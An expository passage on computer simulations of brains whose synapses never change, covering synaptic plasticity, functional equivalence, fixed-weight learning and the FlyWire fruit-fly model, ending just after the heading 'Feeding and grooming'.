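# Brain simulations without learning or synaptic plasticity: functional equivalence and moral status

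## What brain simulations copy and what plasticity does

A brain simulation is a computer program that models the neurons of a nervous system and the connections between them. Neuroscientists use these programs to test ideas about how brains work, and some hope to run a whole human brain on a computer one day. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes simulations ranging from basic models of every neuron in a worm or a fruit fly to a 2024 run at Fudan University in China, which simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, at 1/120th of natural speed. The Fudan group had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

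In a living brain, the connections between neurons change with use, and much of what an animal learns lies in those changes. A program can leave out these changes and compute what the neurons do with every connection fixed at its initial strength. To judge how much such a program has in common with the brain it copies, we need to know what the connections do and what changes in them add.

### One small circuit

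A neuron keeps a voltage across its cell membrane. When its inputs push that voltage high enough, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. At a synapse, the junction with the next neuron, the spike makes the sending cell release a chemical transmitter. The transmitter binds to receptors on the receiving cell and raises or lowers that cell's voltage. The synaptic weight is the strength of this effect.

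The sea slug *Aplysia californica* has about 20,000 neurons, some a millimetre across (Zhao, Wang and Martin, 2009, *Preparation of Aplysia Sensory-motor Neuronal Cell Cultures*). When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug pulls in its gill. The circuit for this reflex is small enough to trace by hand. Part of it is a direct connection from sensory neurons, which fire at the touch, to motor neurons, which contract the gill.

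This circuit's voltages and firing rates make up its activity state, which jumps when the touch comes and settles soon after. The weight of the synapse between the sensory and motor neurons barely changes during a single touch, but it determines how strongly the motor neuron responds. A connectome, the map of a nervous system's neurons and synapses, records which cell connects to which and at how many places, but not the voltages or firing rates.

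Even this reflex changes with experience. Kandel (2012), in *The molecular biology of memory*, counts five forms of learning in it. The simplest is habituation, in which repeated harmless touches produce weaker and weaker withdrawal. In sensitization, a shock to the tail makes the withdrawal from later touches stronger. In the short term, habituation occurs because the sensory neuron releases less transmitter, and sensitization because it releases more. This changes the weight of the connection but not the cells or the wiring.

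### How synapses change

Synaptic plasticity is the process by which neural activity changes the weights of synapses, or adds or removes synapses. Its several forms last for very different lengths of time.

Short-term plasticity fades within milliseconds to minutes. Hennig (2013), in *Theoretical models of synaptic short term plasticity*, starts from a model in which short-term depression, a brief weakening, is a supply problem. The sending cell keeps its transmitter in small packets called vesicles, and each spike uses up a fraction $p$ of those ready for release. If $n$ is the share of the store that is full, and the store refills with a time constant $\tau_r$, usually on the order of seconds, then

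$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{1-n}{\tau_r} - \sum_j \delta(t-t_j)\,p\,n$$

The first term refills the store and the second removes $pn$ at each spike time $t_j$. At a steady rate of $\nu$ spikes per second, $n$ settles at $1/(p\nu\tau_r + 1)$. If $p = 0.5$ and $\tau_r$ = 1 second, a cell that fires ten times a second keeps its store one-sixth full, and each spike has one-sixth of the effect it would have after a rest. Short-term facilitation has the opposite effect, because calcium left over from one spike raises $p$ for the next, typically for some tens of milliseconds. After a long burst a synapse can stay stronger for minutes, according to *Short-term plasticity and modulation of synaptic transmission*, a paper on synapses of the inner ear.

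These brief changes are mostly irrelevant to memory, but Hennig points out that they occur on the same timescale as stimuli and behaviour, so they directly affect what a circuit computes. A simulation that omits all plasticity may therefore get some responses wrong within the first second, even when no learning is needed.

Long-term plasticity lasts from an hour to years. It either strengthens a synapse (long-term potentiation) or weakens it (long-term depression). Kandel reports that in the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory of facts and events, one rapid train of stimuli strengthens a synapse for one to three hours without new protein, while four or more trains strengthen it for at least a day and require new protein. At one much-studied class of synapse, the receiving cell first adds receptors to strengthen the synapse or removes them to weaken it, and structural changes follow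 later (Lüscher and Malenka, 2012, *NMDA Receptor-Dependent Long-Term Potentiation and Long-Term Depression (LTP/LTD)*).

Whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on a timing difference of a few thousandths of a second. In *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, Bi and Poo (1998) recorded from pairs of connected rat neurons in a dish and made both fire 60 times, once a second. When the receiving cell fired within 20 milliseconds after its input arrived, the synapse was stronger by an average of 48.4% 20 to 30 minutes later. When the receiving cell fired shortly before the input, the synapse weakened by an average of 18.0%. A drug that blocks one type of receptor abolished both effects. Neuroscientists call this pattern spike-timing-dependent plasticity. It is appealing as a mechanism for learning because it strengthens inputs that could have helped cause a spike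 and weakens those that came too late.

Theorists write all such effects as a learning rule. In the notation of Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, the weight $w_{ij}$ of the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ changes as

$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = G(w_{ij},\ \mathrm{pre}_j,\ \mathrm{post}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pre}_j$ and $\mathrm{post}_i$ stand for the activity of the sending and the receiving cell. A fixed-weight simulation is the case in which $G$ is zero for every synapse at all times.

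Choosing a $G$ other than zero can make the network unstable. Hebbian rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthen synapses between cells that fire together. A stronger synapse makes joint firing more likely, which strengthens the synapse again. In brains, homeostatic plasticity counteracts this by scaling all of a neuron's incoming weights up or down together, which returns the neuron towards its usual firing rate. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* explains that because the scaling is multiplicative, it preserves the weights' relative strengths, so it need not disturb a memory stored in them. But the scaling is slow. *Models of Metaplasticity* gives about a day for neurons in culture and two to three days in the visual cortex of living animals. Zenke and Gerstner's simulations needed a correction within seconds to minutes to prevent runaway activity, and they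 conclude that some faster stabilizing process must exist. A modeller who adds only a Hebbian rule and the slow scaling measured in experiments will probably get runaway activity, which is one practical reason to keep the weights fixed.

Synapses also appear and disappear. In *Aplysia*, Kandel reports, the sensory neurons of habituated animals make 35% fewer connections than those of untrained animals, while long-term sensitization more than doubles the number of their terminals. In mammals, researchers track dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron that receive many of its incoming synapses. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* cites losses of 13–20% of spines and gains of 5–8% over two weeks in the cortex of juvenile mice. Spines change less in adult brains. *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex* found that most spines in four monkeys were highly stable,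 though only 40% of newly formed ones persisted over months. A connectome therefore records a brain's connections at one moment, and it becomes outdated faster in a young brain than in an old one.

### Plasticity, neuromodulation and learning

In the slug, neuromodulation triggers plasticity, so the two are easy to confuse. The shock to the tail activates a separate group of neurons, the most important of which release serotonin. The serotonin sets off a chain of reactions that makes the sensory neuron release more transmitter per spike, but it does not transmit the touch signal from the siphon. The serotonin's action is neuromodulation, and the resulting change in the synapse is plasticity. One brief application of serotonin to the cells in a dish strengthens the synapse for minutes, and repeated, spaced applications can strengthen it for more than a week. In Zenke and Gerstner's scheme,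 a modulator can be an additional input to $G$.

A simulation can include neuromodulation or synaptic plasticity without the other. Simulated serotonin might temporarily make neurons more excitable without changing any synaptic weights. Another simulation might update its weights with a spike-timing rule but include no neuromodulators.

Learning is a lasting change in behaviour, or in the capacity for it, that experience causes by any mechanism. A synapse that runs short of vesicles for a second has shown plasticity, but nobody would say that the animal has learned anything. Conversely, *Biological function simulation in neuromorphic devices* links several kinds of learning, including spatial learning and fear conditioning, to lasting changes in a neuron's own electrical properties rather than in its synapses. Kandel, who did much of the work that ties memory to synapses, also warns that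 strengthening a synapse is not enough to store a complex memory, because the change has to alter the flow of signals through a whole group of neurons. So "it cannot learn" does not follow by definition from "its synapses never change", although the evidence in animals ties the two closely together.

### Three kinds of simulation

Suppose an experimenter touches the siphon ten times, pausing between touches long enough for the voltages to settle. The living slug habituates, and its tenth withdrawal is weaker than its first. Programs that could all be called "a simulation of the slug" would behave quite differently from one another.

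One kind of simulation starts from a connectome. The modeller takes the wiring from a scan, gives each connection a weight (often based on how many synapses the scan shows), chooses an equation for how a neuron turns input into spikes, and lets activity spread. Schons describes a fruit-fly model of this kind, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024. When the group fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. A fixed-weight simulation responds to new input, including input that nobody ever tried on the animal. A simulation of the slug would withdraw the gill as strongly at the tenth touch as at the first, because activity returns to rest after each touch and nothing else has changed. It can retain information only while activity continues. In a network with loops, a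 pattern of firing may outlast the stimulus that started it, but it is unclear how much a network could do with that alone.

The second kind, the fitted model, starts from recordings. A fitting program adjusts the model's parameters until its output resembles what experimenters measured, then holds them constant. This kind overlaps somewhat with the first, since a modeller may take the wiring from a connectome and fit the unknown weights to recordings. The fitting program changes the weights to reduce an error, which may look like learning, but nothing the simulated animal meets afterwards changes them further. The model responds to new input if it has a channel for input, though how well is uncertain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, note that passive recordings often fail to single out one set of parameters. Two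 models can then fit the same recording equally well but predict different responses to a touch that nobody recorded. A fitted model might even show the decline over the ten touches if the modeller includes the recent history of touches in its input, but the decline would reflect only the touches in that history.

A replay only plays back recorded activity. If the recording covers all ten touches, the replay shows the withdrawal fading exactly as it did in the animal, so it matches the animal better than the fixed-weight simulation does. But it would show the same fading if the experimenter touched the siphon once, shocked the tail, or did nothing, because it does not respond to input. It also retains nothing from one run to the next. A close match to recorded behaviour is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a program can do what the animal was doing when it was recorded.

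### What a frozen copy keeps

A simulation that cannot form new memories may still contain old ones. Kandel stresses that the synapses that carry the signal from touch to gill in the slug also store the memory of the shocks, and that there are no separate memory cells for this reflex. If a simulation copies a sensitized slug's synaptic weights and holds them fixed, it will overreact to a touch just as the slug did. The copy keeps what the slug learned before the scan, but this circuit can't store anything new by changing its weights.

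All this depends on the scan capturing the synaptic weights, which current scans do only partly. Electron microscopy, the source of nearly all existing connectomes at this resolution, shows where the synapses are. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that it gives little information about receptor types and the other molecules that synaptic strength depends on. Long-term sensitization should be visible in such a scan because it more than doubles the number of terminals. Short-term sensitization, in which existing terminals only release more transmitter, could easily be missed. A copy might therefore keep an animal's older memories but lose those from the hour before it died.

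Researchers also disagree about whether synapses hold the whole memory. *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression* in *Aplysia* reports bringing back a long-term memory after erasing both its effect on behaviour and its trace at the synapses. If some of the memory is stored elsewhere in the cell, even a perfect list of synaptic weights would leave that part out.

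### Simulation, emulation and three questions

Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguish simulation from emulation. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches its target's outputs but does not necessarily reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a stated level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. "Simulation" is also used more loosely for any program that imitates a brain, as in the phrase "fixed-weight simulation."

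A replay is clearly not an emulation. It is harder to say whether the simulated slug with fixed weights is one. Its first withdrawal has the same cellular and synaptic causes as the animal's, but it lacks the process that weakens the animal's tenth. Whether it counts as an emulation depends on how much of the animal's causal dynamics an emulation must reproduce, and over how long. Schons includes activity-driven changes in wiring in his list of components that any viable emulation must have, and adds that no existing model has all of them.

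How much of an animal's behaviour can a simulation reproduce if its synapses never change? If it can reproduce a good deal, is it functionally equivalent to the brain it copies? Functional equivalence here means responding in the same way over a stated set of inputs and length of time, within a stated tolerance and at a stated level of detail. Does the absence of learning bear on whether the simulation is conscious, or on whether it has moral status, meaning that its interests would count for its own sake?

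## What functional equivalence requires of a system that changes

A brain that learns has two sets of variables. Let $x$ be its activity state, the list of all its voltages and firing rates, and let $W$ be the list of all its synaptic weights. If $u$ is the input from the senses, a plastic brain follows two equations:

$$x' = f(x,u,W), \qquad W' = g(x,u,W)$$

The prime stands for a rate of change. The function $f$ describes how activity leads to more activity, and $g$ is the learning rule for all the synapses at once. The frozen copy has the same $f$, but its weights stay at $W_0$, their values at the moment of copying:

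$$x^{*\prime} = f(x^*,u,W_0)$$

At that moment the two systems are in the same state. If they then receive the same input, and we ignore noise, every later difference between them comes from $g$.

Whether the copy is functionally equivalent to the brain depends on what we compare. We have to choose a set of inputs $U$, a length of time $T$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a level of description $h$. The last of these is a rule that picks out which quantities to compare. For one purpose $h$ might return only the commands to the muscles, and for another it might return the voltage of every neuron. Relative to those choices, the copy is functionally equivalent to the brain if

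$$|h(x(t),W(t)) - h(x^*(t),W_0)| \le \varepsilon$$

for every input in $U$ and every time $t$ from 0 to $T$.

The tolerance can't be zero, because no two physical systems match exactly. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz (2026) therefore borrows a condition from the philosophy of scientific models, that the measured values must stay within an accepted margin of error. We can use the brain's own noise to estimate how wide that margin should be. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) argues that a simulation need not reproduce exactly what a brain did on one occasion, as long as it does something the brain might have done had its background noise been a little different. Suppose an animal turns left on 70% of trials. A copy that also turns left on 70% of trials matches it well, even though the two would turn the same way on only 58% of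 trials if their noise is independent. For noisy systems, then, $h$ should return probabilities of responses.

### One cell and ten pairings

Take a neuron that fires when its total drive reaches 1.0. An odour supplies a drive of 0.6, so the neuron stays silent when the odour comes alone. An experimenter pairs the odour with a shock ten times, and each pairing strengthens the odour's synapse enough to add 0.15. After each pairing the experimenter tests the neuron with the odour alone. Assume that the tests themselves change nothing. (Researchers have trained real flies with odours and shocks, but these numbers are invented.)

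| Pairings so far | Plastic cell | Frozen cell | Same response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, silent | 0.60, silent | yes |
| 1 | 0.75, silent | 0.60, silent | yes |
| 2 | 0.90, silent | 0.60, silent | yes |
| 3 | 1.05, fires | 0.60, silent | no |
| 10 | 2.10, fires | 0.60, silent | no |

The plastic cell and the frozen cell agree on every test given before training. They agree on only the first two of the ten tests that follow a pairing, because the plastic cell responds from the third test on and the frozen cell never does.

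A percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which inputs were tested. If the experimenter had run 100 tests before the training, the cells would have agreed on 102 tests out of 110, or 93%. That looks like a good match, but the frozen cell would still have learned nothing. The failure is also different from noise, because changing the amount of background noise might alter the response on one trial but would not make the frozen cell respond reliably after training.

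Whether the cells match also depends on the level of description and the tolerance. If we compare only spikes, they match through the second test. An electrode inside each cell would show a difference in drive after one pairing, 0.75 against 0.60. With a tolerance of 0.2 on the drive, the cells would match on the first test but not on the second.

An experimenter's tests can also miss learning entirely. If each pairing added only 0.03, the plastic cell's drive would reach 0.90 after ten pairings and the cell would still be silent. An odour 20% stronger would then raise its drive to 1.08 and make it fire, while the frozen cell's drive would reach only 0.72. So the set of inputs has to include the training and also inputs that can reveal what the animal has learned.

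### Functional isomorphs

Two systems can give the same outputs but work differently inside. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, describe how to "unfold" a recurrent network, one whose connections form loops. The modeller copies all the neurons for each time step and lets each copy feed the next. The resulting network has no loops but produces the same outputs for as many steps as there are copies, which matters to the unfolding argument about consciousness. A more extreme case is a lookup table that lists a response to every possible input. Chalmers accepts that such a table might behave like a person and have no mind, so he doesn't rest his case for machine minds on behaviour.

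Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the input. Further rules link these states to the system's outputs. It does not matter what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time. Their states must correspond because a person's sleeping twin might have the same organisation but would not be having the same experiences.

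Chalmers holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences as the original. This is controversial, and Mogensen disputes one of Chalmers's main arguments for it in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. But we can ask whether a frozen copy is a functional isomorph without settling whether Chalmers is right.

The answer depends on what "fine enough" means. At a very coarse grain, the brain has two components, its hemispheres, and many other things also have two interacting parts. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. An animal that would avoid an odour after being shocked in its presence has that disposition even if nobody ever shocks it. Assuming that the animal learns through its synapses, a description that leaves out how they change would not capture this disposition, so it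 would be too coarse.

In the plastic version of the single cell, the odour's synapse is a component with eleven possible values, from 0.60 to 2.10, and a rule moves it up one value whenever odour and shock arrive together. In the frozen version, the synapse has only one value and there is no such rule, so the two versions have different functional organisations.

One might object that this difference doesn't matter when no shock arrives. Suppose that for one afternoon the plastic cell's weights happen not to change, and every voltage in it matches the corresponding voltage in the other cell. It is then unclear why a rule that never operated should count.

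Hilary Putnam claimed that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because we can always label its successive states, say from 12:00 to 12:10, so that they follow the steps of the program. Chalmers replies that going through states in the right order is not enough. For every transition the computation specifies, it must be true that if the system were in the given state and received the given input, it would move to the right next state. This includes transitions that never come up. A system with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible states, must meet at least $10^{1000}$ such conditions.

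A replay of recorded brain activity fails this standard badly because its output doesn't depend on its input. The frozen cell does much better. It satisfies all the conditions about how drive leads to firing when the odour's synapse is at 0.60, but it fails the conditions about how a pairing changes the synapse, even during the quiet afternoon.

In Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons with silicon chips, each chip has to perform exactly the same local function as the neuron it replaces. He adds that if glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, turn out to play a non-trivial role, they count as components and need replacing too. It would be strange to include glial cells on those grounds and leave out changes in synapses, which have a much clearer role in behaviour. A chip that responded like a neuron today but could not change as the neuron changes would not perform the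 same local function.

Isomorphism may be too demanding if it counts every disposition to change. Brains age, and ageing changes behaviour, so a copy that behaved like a person for fifty years but did not age would not be isomorphic to that person. Chalmers sets no time limit on the dispositions that matter. A defender of simulations without plasticity could propose that, for a single second of perception, only the rules that operate within that second count. Some short-term plasticity would still count, because it operates within a second, but most long-term plasticity would not. This proposal changes Chalmers's definition, and its defender would need a reason to choose one second over one hour.

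Brinz explicitly makes the relevant level depend on what the modeller wants to explain. He distinguishes simulating a system from duplicating it, and defines both relative to a scientific model. An artificial heart made of metal and ceramic duplicates a human heart relative to a model of fluid flow, while a non-pumping heart printed from human tissue duplicates it relative to a model of its anatomy. For the brain, Brinz derives six conditions a duplicate must meet from a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, which has a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. One condition is that the duplicate's synapse-like parts show both short-term and long-term plasticity.

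So a frozen copy isn't a duplicate on that model either. But a duplicate's synapses have to change only because Izhikevich and Edelman included changing synapses in their model, and a model without them would not have this condition. Brinz's account leaves more to the modeller than Chalmers's does, but it is stricter in one way. On Brinz's account, an ordinary computer program cannot duplicate a brain even if all its simulated synapses are plastic, because the patterns of charge in the computer's memory only encode the weights. They do not rise and fall in proportion to the weights, as a physical duplicate's properties would.

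Chalmers's principle is that functional isomorphs have the same experiences. It doesn't cover systems with a different organisation, as Chalmers replied when John Searle suggested that silicon implants might gradually paralyse a person. If a frozen copy isn't a functional isomorph, the principle can't be used to argue that the copy is conscious, but this is not an argument that it isn't.

### Learning with fixed weights

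A system with fixed weights can still learn if it stores what it learns in its activity.

A circuit with a feedback loop can match the plastic cell on all ten tests without any change in its weights. The odour adds 0.6 to the responding neuron's drive through a synapse that never changes. The loop is a small group of neurons that excite one another just enough to hold their firing rate at its last level. When odour and shock arrive together, a detector fires and raises this rate by one step, and each step adds 0.15 to the responding neuron's drive. After three pairings, the loop supplies 0.45 and the odour 0.6, so the neuron fires.

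To match the plastic cell when there is no odour, the circuit needs another part. In the plastic cell, the extra drive comes through the odour's synapse, so it is present only when the odour is. The loop is always active, so after seven pairings it would supply 1.05 by itself and fire the neuron in clean air. The designer can prevent this with a gate, a constant inhibition that blocks the loop's signal unless the odour lifts it. An experimenter who tested the circuit only with the odour could not tell whether it had a gate.

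The loop circuit and the plastic cell also differ in what destroys their memories. If the experimenter silences all activity for a moment, the loop's rate drops to zero. When activity returns, the odour supplies only 0.6, so the neuron no longer responds. The plastic cell keeps its stronger synapse. The two are therefore equivalent for inputs made up of odours and shocks, but not if the inputs also include silencing.

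The loop also has to hold its rate very steadily. Suppose it loses a fifth of its activity between pairings, and each test comes straight after a pairing. Its total drive is then 0.97 on the third test and 1.04 on the fourth, so it matches the plastic cell on nine tests of ten. But if the experimenter waits for three such intervals after the tenth pairing, the drive falls to 0.94 and the neuron is silent again. The leaky loop is nearly as good as a changing synapse over a short period, but it eventually loses everything it stored.

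Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that work by changing weights. The theorem applies to most of the networks and algorithms in use at the time. As a demonstration, they transformed a network that learns by backpropagation, a standard way of adjusting weights to reduce errors, into a system whose weights stay constant. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without any change in its synaptic weights.

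In *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (1999), Younger, Conwell and Cotter later described a method for designing such networks. The weights encode a learning algorithm, and signals circulating in loops store what the network has learned. Younger and colleagues compare these loops to short-term memory and the weights of a conventional network to long-term memory.

Recurrent networks can approximate any dynamical system, which helps explain why this works. Kriegeskorte and Golan report that they can do so because a suitable network can take each state to any successor state we choose. A plastic brain is also a dynamical system, whose state consists of both $x$ and $W$. A large enough network with fixed weights can therefore approximate the brain by using the activity of some of its neurons to represent the brain's weights.

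A fixed-weight network that learned in the same way might have to be very large. Clark and Abbott (2023) point out in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics* that letting synapses vary raises the number of variables from the order of $N$, the number of neurons, to the order of $N^2$. A thousand neurons that all connect to one another have about a million weights, so the fixed-weight network might have to maintain up to a million values as activity.

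This gives little reason to think that a copy of an actual brain with fixed weights could learn as the original did. The theorem concerns networks built for the purpose, with weights that encode a learning algorithm. A copy of an animal's brain has the animal's wiring, and the animal relied on changing synapses for much of its learning. Some loops in the copy might hold information for a while, but there is no reason to expect them to reproduce everything the synapses did. Fixed weights in a copied brain are therefore still good evidence that it has lost much of the animal's ability to learn.

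### Weights as state variables

The loop circuit raises a question about the word "static", because its equations are the same as the plastic cell's. Let $r$ be the loop's contribution and $w$ the weight of the odour's synapse in the plastic cell. Each pairing raises both by 0.15. When the odour comes, the drive is $0.6 + r$ in the loop circuit and $w$ in the plastic cell, so the equations match if we write $w = 0.6 + r$. We called $r$ activity and $w$ a weight because of what they are made of.

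This can be done for any plastic system. Put all the variables into one list, $z = (x, W)$, and combine $f$ and $g$ into one function $F$. Then

$$z' = F(z,u)$$

and $F$ never changes. What looked like a brain with changing parameters is now a larger system with fixed ones. Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, discuss this equivalence between learning algorithms and systems whose equations have fixed coefficients. In *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks* (1993), they show that a network can receive its variable weights as inputs instead of having them built into its connections. In their example this only doubles the number of neurons.

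The distinction between weights and activations is even weaker on a computer. Brinz notes that a digital simulation of a neural network stores each weight and each activation as a number in memory, usually using 32 capacitors for each. The hardware handles both in the same way. Even a simulation with fully plastic synapses runs on a program that doesn't change, so it could correctly be called "static" at the level of the program.

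Some networks with fixed weights can also be described as networks whose weights change. Clark and Abbott cite a proof that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is equivalent to a recurrent network whose weights change with its activity.

We can't separate weights from activity by speed alone. Clark and Abbott say that the division between short-term and long-term plasticity is little more than a convention, because some Hebbian changes are brief. In much of their work, the synapses are only 2.5 times slower than the neurons. The store of transmitter vesicles at a synapse also runs down and refills within seconds, so a modeller could count it as part of the activity state and say that the weights are fixed, or count it as part of the weight and say that the weights change. The model would behave the same either way.

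The frozen copy is more static than the brain because it has lost part of the brain's state, and relabelling cannot restore it. The brain's state is $(x, W)$ and the copy's is only $x^*$. The Izhikevich and Edelman model has two equations for each neuron and four for each synapse, or about two million for the neurons and two billion for the synapses. Three of the four at each synapse track its strength, an enzyme that helps to change the strength, and the local concentration of dopamine. If we hold the strength constant, the enzyme and the dopamine no longer affect anything else in the equations, so about a billion variables stop affecting the neurons. The half a billion strengths still shape what each neuron receives, but experience can no longer change them, and no other part of the model stores learning in their place.

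So it's better to ask which variables experience can set, how long they keep their values, and whether they affect later responses. In the plastic cell, $w$ is such a variable. In the loop circuit, $r$ is also such a variable, but only while activity continues. The frozen cell has no such variable, apart from activity that is still dying away.

### How far a frozen copy can drift

The synaptic weights in a living brain change even outside training sessions, so the activity of a copy with fixed weights gradually diverges from the brain's. We can put an upper bound on how quickly this happens.

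Two quantities matter. Let $b$ be the largest error that frozen weights cause in the rate of change of activity, which is the largest value of $|f(x,u,W) - f(x,u,W_0)|$ over the period. Let $L$ be the sensitivity of the dynamics to state: if two activity states differ by some amount, their rates of change differ by at most $L$ times that amount. The gap $|x - x^*|$ can then grow for two reasons. The weights are wrong, which adds at most $b$ per unit of time. The states already differ, which adds at most $L$ times the current gap. In symbols, the gap grows no faster than

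$$b + L\,|x - x^*|$$

If both systems start in the same state and receive the same input, a standard result called Grönwall's inequality gives, after a time $T$,

$$|x - x^*| \le \frac{b}{L}\left(e^{LT} - 1\right)$$

With $L$ = 1 per second and $b$ = 0.01 per second, the bound is about 0.017 after one second and 1.47 after five. In the conditioning example, the odour left the neuron 0.4 short of firing. If we measure activity on the same scale, the bound reaches 0.4 after 3.7 seconds. Using more accurate starting weights to cut $b$ to a tenth of its size delays this only until 6.0 seconds, because the gap can grow exponentially.

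This guarantee covers the worst case, because the calculation assumes that the weights always push the copy in the worst direction and that every difference grows as fast as it can. In a real network, many errors cancel or die out. If the dynamics are contracting, meaning that two activity states under the same input and weights approach each other at rate $c$ or faster, then the gap can never exceed $b/c$. With $c$ = 1 per second and the same $b$, the copy stays within 0.01 of the brain for as long as $b$ stays that small. *Modeling and Contractivity of Neural-Synaptic Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2022) gives sufficient conditions for contraction in four models where neurons and synapses change together. The conditions depend on how fast activity and weights decay, how many connections a neuron receives, and how strong the synapses can get.

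The stability that would keep a frozen copy accurate also limits how long a network can remember. When the combined dynamics of neurons and synapses are contracting, two networks with different histories converge once they receive the same input, so whatever either had learned before eventually fades. Contraction also rules out a loop that holds its last firing rate.

The bound also assumes that the brain and the copy keep receiving the same input. Once an animal acts on what it has learned, it goes to different places and senses different things, so a copy with its own body would soon receive different input. Another problem is that $b$ may be large even when each synapse changes very little. In the model that Clark and Abbott study, each weight has a fixed random part and a plastic part. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the plastic part is about a hundredth the size of the fixed part (if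 the two have similar strength settings). The random parts largely cancel when a neuron adds up its inputs, whereas the plastic parts can all push towards recent patterns of activity, so the combined effect of the plastic parts can be as large as that of the random parts. Clark and Abbott warn that an experimenter measuring single synapses could miss plasticity this weak, even though it has a dramatic effect on the network.

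They also examined what happens when plasticity suddenly stops and the weights stay fixed, which is very close to copying a brain at one moment and running it without plasticity. They started from networks whose activity was chaotic, never settling or repeating. When plasticity had been weak, activity stayed chaotic and kept no trace of its state at the moment of freezing. When plasticity had been stronger, activity was still chaotic but fluctuated around that state. When it had been very strong, activity settled into a steady pattern close to that state. Once the synapses could change again, activity was chaotic in all three cases. *Statistical physics of learning in high-dimensional chaotic systems* (2023) reports the same three outcomes in simulations of a related model.

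With very strong plasticity, the frozen copy would be stuck in one pattern of activity while the original's activity kept changing, even without training or new input. With weak plasticity, it might be hard to tell from the statistics of the copy's activity that plasticity was missing. Clark and Abbott's networks have random connections between all their neurons, unlike any brain, so we need models with real wiring to find out how much behaviour remains when the weights are fixed.

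## Simulations built from fixed wiring diagrams

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the Berkeley model of the fruit fly's brain, in which synaptic weights never change. The researchers built the model from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult fly's brain. It has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They stimulated its taste and touch neurons for one second at a time and compared the results with experiments on living flies.

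### From synapse counts to spikes

A connectome lists how many synapses each neuron makes onto every other neuron, but a model also needs to know whether those synapses excite or inhibit. Shiu and colleagues relied on a program that predicts each synapse's transmitter from its appearance under the electron microscope. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. The weight of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is then

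$$w_{ij} = s_j\,n_{ij}\,W_{syn}$$

Here $s_j$ is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses. $W_{syn}$, the strength of a single synapse, is 0.275 millivolts everywhere in the brain.

Each neuron follows a leaky integrate-and-fire equation, one of the simplest descriptions of a spiking cell. Input pushes the neuron's voltage $v_i$ up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. A second variable, $g_i$, keeps track of recent input:

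$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by $w_{ij}$ after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds and then fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage follows more slowly, with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds. It rests at −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45, the neuron fires, and the voltage drops back to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

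Suppose one neuron makes 100 excitatory synapses onto another that is at rest. A single spike raises $g_i$ by 27.5 millivolts, but this input fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 millivolts needed to reach the threshold. If two such neurons fire together, the voltage rises by about 8.7 millivolts and the receiving neuron fires.

Only $v_i$ and $g_i$ change during a run, about 255,000 numbers in all. The model has no short-term or long-term plasticity, so the hundredth spike through a synapse has the same effect as the first. It also has no background activity, so a neuron stays silent until something excites it. Once the input stops, the neuron's voltage returns to rest within a fraction of a second unless a loop of other neurons keeps exciting it.

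Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the parameters from earlier measurements and models of flies. They adjusted only $W_{syn}$, choosing a value at which 100 spikes per second in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the same value for everything else. The results did not depend much on this value. Raising or lowering it by 30% reduced the model's overall accuracy from 91% to 88% or 85%. The signs of the connections mattered more. When they made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

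### Feeding and grooming

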